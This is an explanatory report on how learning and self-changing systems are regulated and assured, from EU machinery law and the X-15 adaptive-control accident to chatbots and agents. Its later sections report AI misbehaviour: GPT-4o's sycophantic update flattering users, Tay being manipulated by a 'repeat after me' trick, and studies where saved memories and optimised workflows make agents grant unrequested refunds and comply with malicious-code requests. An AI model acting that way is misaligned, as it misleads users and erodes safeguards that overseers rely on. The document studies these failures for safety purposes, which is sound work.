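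Part of the Regulation supports Intertek's reasoning. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or it is uncertain how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both conditions could apply equally to a fixed neural network and to one that keeps learning.

However, the wording fits the narrower reading better. Part A refers to components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If every learned component were self-evolving, the lawmakers could have written "safety components using machine learning". The rule on risk assessment also refers to hazards that arise during the machine's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a fixed network's behaviour does not evolve after sale. IBF Solutions, which sells software for machinery compliance, similarly describes the new problem as self-learning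 software that may change or expand the functions a product had when it entered the market.

Official guidance does not settle the question. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, with one subgroup working on AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the first four chapters of the Commission's guide, which cover cybersecurity, seating, vibration and overhead power lines, became available in October 2026, and the expert group endorsed them on 5 November. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI. Even the finished guide will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

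The dispute's practical effect depends on how the manufacturer sells the detector. A detector sold separately is a protective device under Part B, so it needs a notified body under either reading until suitable harmonised standards exist. If the robot manufacturer builds the detector into the arm, the need for a notified body probably depends on which reading is correct, because Annex I does not list robot arms and Part B does not mention built-in detectors. Under the narrower reading, the manufacturer could assess the arm and its detector without a notified body, but under Intertek's reading the detector would need one.

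### How the AI Act treats change

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, addresses learning after sale more clearly. If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15(4) requires its developers to eliminate or reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

Such a loop could develop in the robot arm. Suppose its detector learns each night from the day's pictures and treats every picture in which it found nobody as an example of an empty floor. If it misses a worker crouching behind a pallet, it learns to treat a crouching worker as part of the floor. The next day it is more likely to miss someone in the same position, which adds more wrong examples. One remedy is to label the pictures using an independent sensor, such as a pressure mat, so that the detector does not train on its own mistakes.

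Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment for such a change. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans, but it can cover learning in operation as well as new versions.

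The Machinery Regulation uses the same term more narrowly. A change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either further guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

An unplanned update might make the detector miss one approaching person in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000. This would probably be a substantial modification under the AI Act's definition because it affects the system's accuracy. It might not be one under the Machinery Regulation, because the manufacturer could fix the problem by reinstalling the old network, without adding a guard. The manufacturer would still have to act, because the Regulation requires immediate correction, withdrawal or recall of machines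 that do not comply.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The AI Act's rules on change were due to apply to high-risk AI in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended this arrangement. It came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list where only a few provisions apply directly, and these do not include Articles 15(4) and 43(4).

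The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the legislators have empowered it to adopt. These must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

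The omnibus lists the AI Act provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. The list includes the technical requirements for high-risk systems, so the duty to control feedback loops should carry over. It also includes quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It omits Article 43(4) and the definition of substantial modification. The delegated acts may therefore require a manufacturer to document planned changes without adopting the AI Act's rule that such changes need no new assessment. The Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification would then still apply.

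The dispute over fixed models could also determine who has to follow the new requirements. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. If a fixed, built-in detector does not need assessment by a notified body, it may not count as high-risk, and the delegated acts would not apply to it.

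From 20 January 2027 until August 2028, manufacturers have to follow the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, including those for self-evolving machines. Machines already on the market under the old Directive by 20 January 2027 can continue to be sold, and certificates issued under the Directive remain valid until they expire.

### Four versions of the robot arm

The table applies these rules to a detector that the robot manufacturer builds into the arm.

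| Detector | Self-evolving? | Assessment before sale | Main duties concerning change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed network | Probably not, but disputed | By the manufacturer; by a notified body on Intertek's reading | Keep the network within the limits set in the risk assessment |
| (b) Network retrained each quarter by the manufacturer | Probably not, but disputed | As for (a) | Ensure that every version complies; log each upload for five years |
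| (c) Network that adapts daily on the arm | Yes | By a notified body | Prevent hazardous changes; record safety decisions for a year; keep the arm correctable; control feedback loops once the delegated acts apply |
| (d) Conventional detector designed with AI help | No | By the manufacturer | The same as for any conventional detector |

In version (b), the updates are not substantial modifications under the Machinery Regulation because the manufacturer planned them before sale. The manufacturer remains responsible for the compliance of the arms it has sold and those it is still producing, so a bad update can still be unlawful. If a notified body has certified a particular version, the manufacturer must also check whether the certificate covers the next one. EU type-examination normally requires manufacturers to report changes that may affect compliance and to get additional approval for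 them.

Responsibility can shift if someone else retrains the network. A factory owner who trains it on the factory's own video takes on the manufacturer's duties if the result is a substantial modification. The threshold is lower for a dealer, who takes on those duties if the dealer's change might affect compliance.

Version (c) is the hardest to justify. ISO/IEC TR 5469 excludes learning in operation from safety functions, whereas the Machinery Regulation allows it as long as no change could lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer could hardly show this for a network that can change all its weights. One solution is to combine a fixed detector with the adaptive one and stop the arm if either detects a person. The adaptive detector could cause additional stops but never cancel a stop by the fixed detector. The notified body could concentrate on the fixed detector, though it would still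 have to check that additional stops are safe, for example that the arm does not drop its box. This design also limits what learning can achieve, because learning cannot remove the fixed detector's false alarms.

In version (d), engineers might use a language model to write the program for an ordinary laser scanner. The Machinery Regulation's categories depend on the finished product, so this use of AI does not move the scanner into Part A. The manufacturer still has to show that the program is safe, and authorities can ask for the source code if they need it to check compliance. If the engineers had used AI to train a network that was installed in the arm, the product would be version (a).

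### The missing standards

Manufacturers have little help in showing that any of the first three versions is safe. In January 2025 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for machinery standards that cover AI safety functions, with the most urgent due by 20 January 2026. At the expert group's meeting that April, the representative of CEN-CENELEC, which develops the standards, knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI and suggested that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that there were still no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation.

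The omnibus lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act until machinery has its own, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Official Journal published the reference to the first of these, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions. The standard covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. It could help a robot manufacturer organise its quarterly updates, but it does not specify how often a detector may miss a person.

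More specific guidance exists outside the harmonised standards. ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report from 2021, discusses how machine learning affects the risk assessment of machinery. The draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment, includes this content and addresses unintended self-developing behaviour. The new standard may not have legal effect even once it is finished. After a 2024 judgment by the Court of Justice on public access to standards, copyright problems delayed the publication of references to European standards based on ISO texts. The European Commission's minutes show that these problems were still unresolved in April 2025.

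## Flight controls that adapt in the air

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane went out of control at about 230,000 feet (70 kilometres) and broke apart during its descent, killing the pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. The aircraft's flight control system adjusted its own settings in the air. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with such a system.

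The X-15's system had one main adjustable number for each axis of rotation and changed it by a fixed rule, without machine learning. But it raised the same problem as a neural network that learns in operation, because nobody could know before take-off which settings it would reach in flight. Unlike a packing robot, which can stop if its learning component goes wrong, an aircraft has to keep flying.

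### How the X-15 adjusted itself

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and the X-15 could then climb above 350,000 feet. Near the top, the air was so thin that moving the tail surfaces had almost no effect, but their effect increased rapidly during the descent.

A control system therefore needs a suitable gain, which is how far it moves a control surface to counter a given rotation. With a gain of 0.5, it moves the surface by one degree when the aircraft rotates at two degrees per second. That movement may be too small in thin air. In dense air, a high gain can make each correction overshoot, so the aircraft starts to oscillate.

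Two of the three X-15s had fixed gains, and the third had the adaptive system. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked. When the pilot moved the stick, a simple model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate, with a lag of half a second in pitch. The system compared this with the measured rotation, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.

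A device called the gain changer kept the gain as high as possible. It measured vibration at the frequency where the control loop would begin to oscillate, and raised the gain if the vibration was weak or lowered it if the vibration was strong. The system could therefore adjust to the air around it without measuring speed or air pressure.

This design did not require accurate aerodynamic data, and the aircraft handled normally even with half an inch of experimental coating on one tail surface. Pilots found the adaptive X-15 better than the other X-15s outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. However, some features they praised, such as automatic attitude hold and a good side stick, did not depend on adaptation.

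The equipment was also reliable. In 65 flights, only two lasting failures affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. But the accident happened on the last flight, and the 64 before it were weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 64 flights without a loss support only the claim that the chance of losing the aircraft is below about one in 21 per flight.

### What happened in 1967

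The gain changer could not distinguish between sources of vibration. According to Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could lower the gain below what the aircraft needed. A large, slow command could instead saturate the electronics and hide the vibration, and the gain would then rise until the control loop became unstable. Thompson and Welsh report that the gain was away from its intended value more often than not, usually without the pilot noticing.

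Such errors were more dangerous because the tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. On two flights, the pitch commands used all the available control, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

The accident began with an experiment in a wing pod. According to NASA (2015), the experiment's commercial motor had worked on earlier flights at lower altitudes, but it produced electrical arcs in thinner air. About 60 seconds after launch, the disturbance from these arcs reached the control system. While it lasted, it repeatedly drove the gains below their intended values and slowed their recovery.

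The aircraft's heading drifted, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet it pointed 15 degrees to the right of its path. It was soon descending sideways and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at about 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was then diving upside down. The adaptive system went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that prevented him from pulling out of the dive. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

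*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) attributes the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures, which also affected Adams's decisions. Engineers had modified an important instrument for a scientific experiment, and it did not show which mode it was in. Ground staff saw problems but did not report them to Adams because they assumed he knew more than they did.

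### Would a modern controller have saved the aircraft?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky built a computer simulation of the aircraft and its adaptive system. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off its heading and went into a spin, much as the real one had.

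Dydek and colleagues then replaced the original system with a modern adaptive controller. It used more measurements, allowed for the limits of the tail surfaces and had a mathematical proof of stability. The simulated aircraft completed its flight despite the same failure. They concluded that all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. They returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), again with a controller that had a stability proof and allowed for saturated control surfaces.

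The evidence does not fully support the conclusion about all the flights. The 80% loss was an assumption that reproduced much of the accident. Thompson and Welsh, who had data from the flight, describe a disturbance to the gains, not a weakened tail surface. The simulation also used a simple automatic controller in place of the pilot, so it could not test how Adams would have responded to misleading instruments. It shows that the modern controller can withstand a severe failure that the simulated original cannot, but not that Adams would have lived.

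The proof of stability is still an important difference. The original system had none, so its engineers had to rely on simulation and flight tests.

### Adaptive control with one unknown

*Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024) introduces the modern method using an aircraft's roll rate as an example. A simplified version of that example, with invented numbers, shows how a proof can cover settings that nobody knows in advance.

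Suppose an aircraft is rolling at 10 degrees per second, as the pilot has commanded. Its roll rate p changes according to

p′ = kp + u

Here p′ is how fast the roll rate is changing, u is the effect of the control surfaces, and k describes how much the airframe's motion reinforces its own roll. For the undamaged aircraft, k is 0. Engineers describe the response they want with a reference model, where pₘ is the model's roll rate and r is the command:

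pₘ′ = 2(r − pₘ)

Damage now changes k from 0 to 1, and the controller has no direct measurement of k. If it kept using u = 2(r − p), which was right for the undamaged aircraft, the roll rate would climb to 20 degrees per second, twice what the pilot wanted. An adaptive controller instead keeps an estimate of k, written k̂, and subtracts its effect:

u = 2(r − p) − k̂p

The error e is the difference between the aircraft and the model, p − pₘ. The update law says how fast the estimate changes:

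k̂′ = 0.1 × e × p

The number 0.1 is the learning rate. If the aircraft rolls faster than the model, the estimate rises and the controller pushes back harder.

The first steps can be worked out by hand, a tenth of a second at a time. Just after the damage, the roll rate is increasing by 10 degrees per second every second, so it rises from 10 to 11 degrees per second in the first step. The error is then 1, and the estimate rises by 0.1 × 1 × 11 × 0.1 = 0.11. The last column of the table gives V, a combined measure of the errors in the roll rate and the estimate.

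| Seconds after damage | Roll rate p | Error e | Estimate k̂ | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 0.32 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 12.3 | 2.3 | 0.87 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 9.4 | −0.6 | 0.98 | 0.2 |

The roll rate and the estimate both overshoot before they settle, but V falls throughout. This is the basis of the stability proof, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The measure is

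V = ½e² + 5(k̂ − k)²

From the equations above, the error changes at the rate e′ = −2e + (k − k̂)p. Differentiating V therefore gives

V′ = −2e² + (k − k̂)pe + (k̂ − k)pe = −2e²

The last two terms cancel for any value of k, which is why designers choose this update law. Since V′ is never positive, V never increases. It starts at 5, so ½e² cannot exceed 5 and the error cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2 degrees per second. Engineers can establish this bound before the flight without predicting how the estimate will change.

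However, they do have to assume how bad the damage can be. If k jumped to 3 instead of 1, V would start at 45, and the guaranteed maximum error would be about 9.5 degrees per second. An assessor would therefore ask for both the proof and evidence about the worst damage the aircraft might suffer.

The proof also does not guarantee that the estimate becomes correct. If the aircraft is not rolling, p is 0 and the update law does not change the estimate. The estimate can stay wrong for an hour and then cause an error as soon as the pilot starts a turn.

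### Where the proof no longer applies

The equations apply only if the control surfaces can supply whatever u the controller commands. To stop the damaged aircraft's roll from accelerating at 10 degrees per second every second, u has to be −10. If the surfaces can supply only −6, the roll rate keeps increasing. The error remains, so the estimate keeps growing, although the surfaces cannot supply the extra correction.

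Designers can prevent this kind of false learning. Dydek and colleagues calculate how much of the error comes from saturated control surfaces and exclude that part from the update. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) also accounts for limits on how fast the surfaces can move, which had caused trouble on the X-15. But no update law can give the surfaces more force. In the example, a controller that can supply only −6 cannot recover an aircraft already rolling at 10 degrees per second.

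Sensor noise causes a slower failure. Suppose the pilot commands no roll and the aircraft is steady, but the sensor is typically off by 1 degree per second in either direction. The controller uses the same false reading for e and p, so their product is positive even when the reading is negative. The estimate rises by about 0.1 per second, or 6 in a minute, although nothing is wrong with the aircraft. The controller then reacts too strongly to every small movement. Because a real aircraft's control surfaces respond with a delay, this can start an oscillation. To limit the drift, Dydek and colleagues add a term that pulls the settings back when they become too large.

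The direction of a control surface's effect also matters. If damage reversed it, each correction would increase the error it was meant to reduce.

Doubling the learning rate to 0.2 would reduce the guaranteed maximum error from 3.2 to 2.2 degrees per second, but sensor noise would make the estimate drift twice as fast. *L1 adaptive control* describes a family of methods that aim to combine fast adaptation with performance limits and safety margins that engineers can calculate in advance. One motive for these methods is the high cost of verifying a flight control system, which rises as the system grows more complex.

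### A neural network that adapted to simulated damage

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System applied these ideas to a neural network on a modified F-15 fighter. The controller used a model of the undamaged aircraft to calculate the control movements needed to produce the desired rotation. After damage, this calculation would be wrong, and the network would learn a correction from the difference between the desired and actual motion. The network's weights had the same role as k̂ in the one-variable example, so the system adjusted many numbers instead of one.

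NASA simulated damage in flight, including a horizontal tail surface stuck in one position. The network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but the pilots encountered a tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections arrive too late and make the motion worse. The one-variable proof does not rule out such a problem because it treats the pilot's command as a fixed input, whereas in flight the pilot reacts to the aircraft while the controller is changing how the aircraft responds.

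Thompson and Welsh report that X-15 pilots also distrusted adaptive systems at first and sometimes felt that the system was flying the aircraft instead of them. Some came to appreciate the benefits, while others had a bad experience and went back to distrusting the systems.

NASA's three main protections in the F-15 tests were limiting the network's output, restricting the flight conditions and having the adaptive system disengage automatically. Limiting the output restricts the harm a bad correction can do, but it also restricts how much damage the network can compensate for.

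Automatic disengagement is safe only if the aircraft can fly without adaptation. In the one-variable example with k = 1, switching off the correction would leave the aircraft rolling at twice the commanded rate, which a pilot could probably manage. With k = 3, the roll rate would grow without limit. In the F-15 tests, NASA simulated the damage, so it could remove the damage along with the adaptation. After real damage, the pilot would have to fly the damaged aircraft without adaptation.

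### A smaller role for adaptation

NASA gave adaptation a more limited role in the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket. An ordinary fixed-gain controller steers the rocket. An adaptive part raises that controller's gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted vibration appears. Engineers can relate this simple rule to the stability margins they already use for conventional controllers.

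In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's pitching motion. The aircraft flew more than 100 trajectories, including extreme cases. The tests provided evidence of how the software behaves in real flight, though not on the rocket itself.

NASA justified the feature partly with a review of launch vehicles from 1990 to 2002, which suggested that better guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated more than 40% of failures that began with other malfunctions. Guidance, navigation and control includes far more than adaptive control, so the figure is weak evidence of how many rockets this feature would save.

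### From testing settings to testing the learning

Before release, engineers can test the settings an adaptive controller starts with, but they also have to test the process that changes those settings in flight. This difficulty is one reason the FAA gives learning AI a low priority.

For the one-variable controller, its developers would need to justify the update law, the learning rate, the starting estimate and the limits on the estimate. They would also need to define when learning must stop, for example while the control surfaces are saturated or a sensor is faulty. The tests would combine different kinds of damage with noise, delays and pilot commands, because a sequence of events can produce settings that no single event would.

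Testing each permitted gain separately would not be enough, because an aircraft may be stable with every gain held constant yet become unstable when the gain changes quickly. Separate evidence is therefore needed that the aircraft remains stable at the rates at which the gain can change.

The choice of analysis also matters. According to NASA, Jeb Orr, one of the engineers who re-examined the X-15 accident, thought that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the limit cycle. His team also used describing function analysis, a method from the early twentieth century that predicts when certain control systems will oscillate. Engineers could have applied it to the X-15 at the time.

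### A trusted backup

Runtime assurance adds a separate monitor and a simpler backup controller. In the Simplex design, a complex controller flies the aircraft while the monitor checks that the backup could still recover it. When the aircraft gets too close to a state from which the backup could not recover it, the monitor switches to the backup. ASTM F3269, an industry standard practice, describes this approach for aircraft with functions too complex to assure by conventional means.

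The monitor must switch to the backup before the aircraft reaches a dangerous state. Suppose an aircraft must never bank more than 60 degrees and can roll at up to 20 degrees per second. The monitor checks the bank angle every tenth of a second, and the aircraft can roll 2 degrees between checks. The backup then needs half a second to stop the roll, during which the aircraft rolls another 5 degrees. The monitor must therefore switch at 53 degrees.

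If damage halves the backup's control power, stopping the roll takes 10 degrees instead of 5. Switching at 53 degrees would then let the aircraft roll to 65. This is a serious problem for adaptive flight control because damage is a main reason for having it, and a backup tested on the undamaged aircraft may fail after damage. Switching earlier would help only if engineers knew how much control power the damage could remove.

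The FAA lists three questions about fixed models that research on runtime assurance must answer. They also apply to a learning controller.

The first question is whether engineers correctly designed the evaluation model, which judges the AI's performance. In the bank-angle example, the monitor has to use the right limit, measure the bank angle accurately and predict how far the aircraft will roll before the backup stops it. If engineers assume the wrong control power, the switching point will be wrong even if the monitor's software has no faults.

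The FAA also asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not the primary system. This would have been hard to answer for the X-15, because Thompson and Welsh concluded that adaptive systems did not substantially improve handling, even for an aircraft with its performance. A better reason for adaptation came from their simulator tests, where the adaptive system kept the aircraft controllable even after they changed its aerodynamics enough to make it unflyable without assistance. The case for an adaptive primary controller is therefore strongest when the aircraft may change greatly, which is also when a fixed backup's safety is hardest to guarantee.

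The FAA's remaining question is how much confidence to place in the backup. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one in 10,000 takeovers fails requires about 30,000 successful takeovers in a row. An aircraft in service should have far too few takeovers to show this, so engineers would need simulation and mathematical proof.

### What a monitor can miss

A monitor checks only the quantities and limits that engineers give it. The X-15 had a partial safeguard of this kind in its fixed-gain channels, which ran alongside the adaptive ones and kept the gain from falling too low. NASA considered this minimum gain satisfactory for emergency flying throughout the X-15's range of conditions. The safeguard did not prevent the accident, in which the heading drifted, the pilot's instruments were misleading and the tail surfaces later saturated.

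A backup can also fail from the same cause as the main system. The X-15's electrical disturbance affected all the aircraft's systems, including an adaptive controller that engineers had supposedly isolated. A second controller with the same power supply or sensors might have failed at the same time. Even one with independent electronics would have relied on the same tail surfaces.

Learning can also reduce safety margins without crossing a limit. If an adaptive controller gradually learns to fly closer to the limits, it needs the backup more often. Failed takeovers then become more frequent even though the backup has not changed, as with the garage door whose new controller relied on the light barrier more often. Each successful takeover would look like proof that the protection worked, so the manufacturer would have to track how often takeovers occur and investigate an increase before a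 takeover fails.

The X-15 team had such a warning in the limit cycles, which it knew about and considered harmless within the control system until one combined with the other failures. Orr advises stopping flights when a system behaves unexpectedly and resuming only after engineers understand the risk.

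## Chatbots and agents that learn from their users

Language systems can adapt to people, much as the X-15's control system adapted to vibration, but people may deliberately mislead them or accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. This adaptation can happen in three ways. A chatbot may learn directly from its conversations. A company may train the next version of its language model, the neural network that writes the text, partly on users' ratings. An agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email or a code editor, may save notes and tools that alter its later behaviour without changing the model's weights.

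### What Microsoft said about Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within about a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft's explanation does not confirm the usual account that Tay learned to post such messages from its users.

Microsoft's website promised users that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that the company had expected the AI to improve through contact with more people. He blamed the failure on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. He did not describe the vulnerability, explain how Tay learned or say whether the attack had changed what it had learned. A spokesperson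 had earlier blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

According to a later account in the Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), Microsoft discovered that Tay would repeat any message sent with the words "repeat after me". Some of the offensive messages may have arisen this way, but Lee's post does not mention this behavior.

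A program with a repeat command could post such messages without learning anything, and removing the command would fix the problem. If Tay had learned from the conversations, Microsoft would have needed to control which ones it learned from. Engineers could have tested whether Tay had learned by asking it the same neutral questions from a new account before and after the attack. Lee's post doesn't report such a test, so Tay is weak evidence about the dangers of learning in operation.

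Tay is better evidence of the limits of testing before release. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot. Its experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot with about 40 million users in China, did not carry over to American Twitter, just as a medical model can fail at a hospital with different patients. Taking Tay offline did not entirely solve the problem either, because Microsoft accidentally put it back on Twitter during testing on 30 March and it began posting again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

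### How user ratings made ChatGPT more flattering

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, changed only when OpenAI trained and released a new version, not during conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

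OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called that explanation "relatively thin", compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good report on a computer outage. According to this second account, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

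OpenAI has not published the weight of each signal, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the new signal could change the result. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer.

| Answer | Primary reward | User rating | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
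| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer when user ratings have a 20% weight, but favours flattery at 40%, even though the primary reward is still higher for the candid answer. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to that weight would therefore look harmless when tested separately but cause flattery together.

OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was common.

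### The tests that passed and the warning that did not count

The update did well in offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI's safety tests mostly checked for harm caused by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

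The numbers for the update were favourable, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained on user approval should score well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. Testing more users would have measured approval more precisely but would not have corrected this bias.

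OpenAI promised to treat personality, hallucination (the invention of facts) and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to give more weight to expert testers. Volunteers might try some updates in an extra "alpha" phase. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI published both accounts within days of the withdrawal, so they contain no evidence of whether these changes work.

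### Why fixed weights do not fix behaviour

OpenAI could compare two versions of GPT-4o because the weights changed only at an update. An agent with a memory can behave differently tomorrow even if nobody updates its model. In simplified form, its output y is

y = f(w, x, M)

where w stands for the model's weights, x for the user's request and M for what the agent retrieves from memory. The developer fixes w, but M can change after every task. Suppose a customer-service agent saves a note that refunds led to high ratings. When the next customer complains, the agent adds the note to its input, and the same weights may now produce a refund that the customer did not ask for.

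Saved tools and workflows have a similar effect. A tool is code that the agent can run again, and a workflow is the sequence of steps it follows, such as writing three answers and choosing one. In the FAA's terms, the language model is learned AI, but the agent as a whole behaves like learning AI.

### Safety before and after self-improvement

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested changes to agents' models, memories, tools and workflows. For memory and workflows, they measured how agents responded to 160 requests for malicious code before and after the change.

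| What changed | Requests refused, before → after | Attacks that succeeded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: strategies saved over three rounds of programming tasks | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of optimisation for programming | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The percentages imply that the agent with memory refused 87 requests, down from 159, while successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases the agent did not refuse, but the attack still failed, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

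The workflow became less safe for a different reason. The optimised version made three independent attempts and selected one, and that step could favour the most detailed answer, which might be the most harmful answer to a malicious request.

The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair could lead the agent to write a tool, and the second tested whether it used the tool safely. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The figure of over 76% in the paper's introduction is for the worst model. Shao and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents that could not save tools, so the experiment shows that saved tools are often unsafe but not that saving them made the agents less safe. In a separate test with malicious code hidden in popular software projects, even the best model refused to turn the project into a tool in only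 7.3% of cases.

Safety also declined in models that changed their own weights by training on data they had generated. That decline was gradual, whereas memory could change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service interactions, the agent stayed safe until a customer gave it a high rating for an unreasonable refund. Its safety dropped sharply between the tests at rounds 50 and 60, so a developer who had approved the agent after round 50 would have had no warning.

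The study has important limits. The programming experiment with memory used one model and one method of saving strategies. In another memory experiment, several leading models gave unsafe responses in more than 60% of cases, and in none without memory. However, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories for its 40 cases by hand, so the results show that misleading memories can cause harm, but not how often agents acquire them. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that larger tests in realistic environments are needed.

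### Evidence that memory causes the change

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best replication in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Keeping the model weights fixed, they let agents based on seven different models save experience from harmless tasks only, then gave the agents harmful web and household tasks. Attack success rose for every model on all three benchmarks.

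To check whether longer inputs could explain the increase, they also removed the memories and expanded the standing instructions to the same length. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful browser tasks.

| Model | Before saving experience | With memories | Without memories, same input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
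| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control makes input length an unlikely explanation, but the expanded instructions could include extra constraints, which might have made the agents more careful. Irrelevant text of the same length would have been a better control.

Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the kind of experience saved. Harmless tasks give an agent many examples of how to finish a job but few of when to refuse. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe. With memories of refusals added, fewer attacks succeeded, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks.

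In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise Shao and colleagues for comparing overall failure rates without tracing individual failures to self-improvement. Das and colleagues tested pairs of personal assistants, one that could change itself and one that could not. They searched for tests that the unchanged assistant would pass and the changed one would fail. In their main result, the self-changing assistants had 316 failures in 720 tests and the others had none, but the zero is largely a result of that search.

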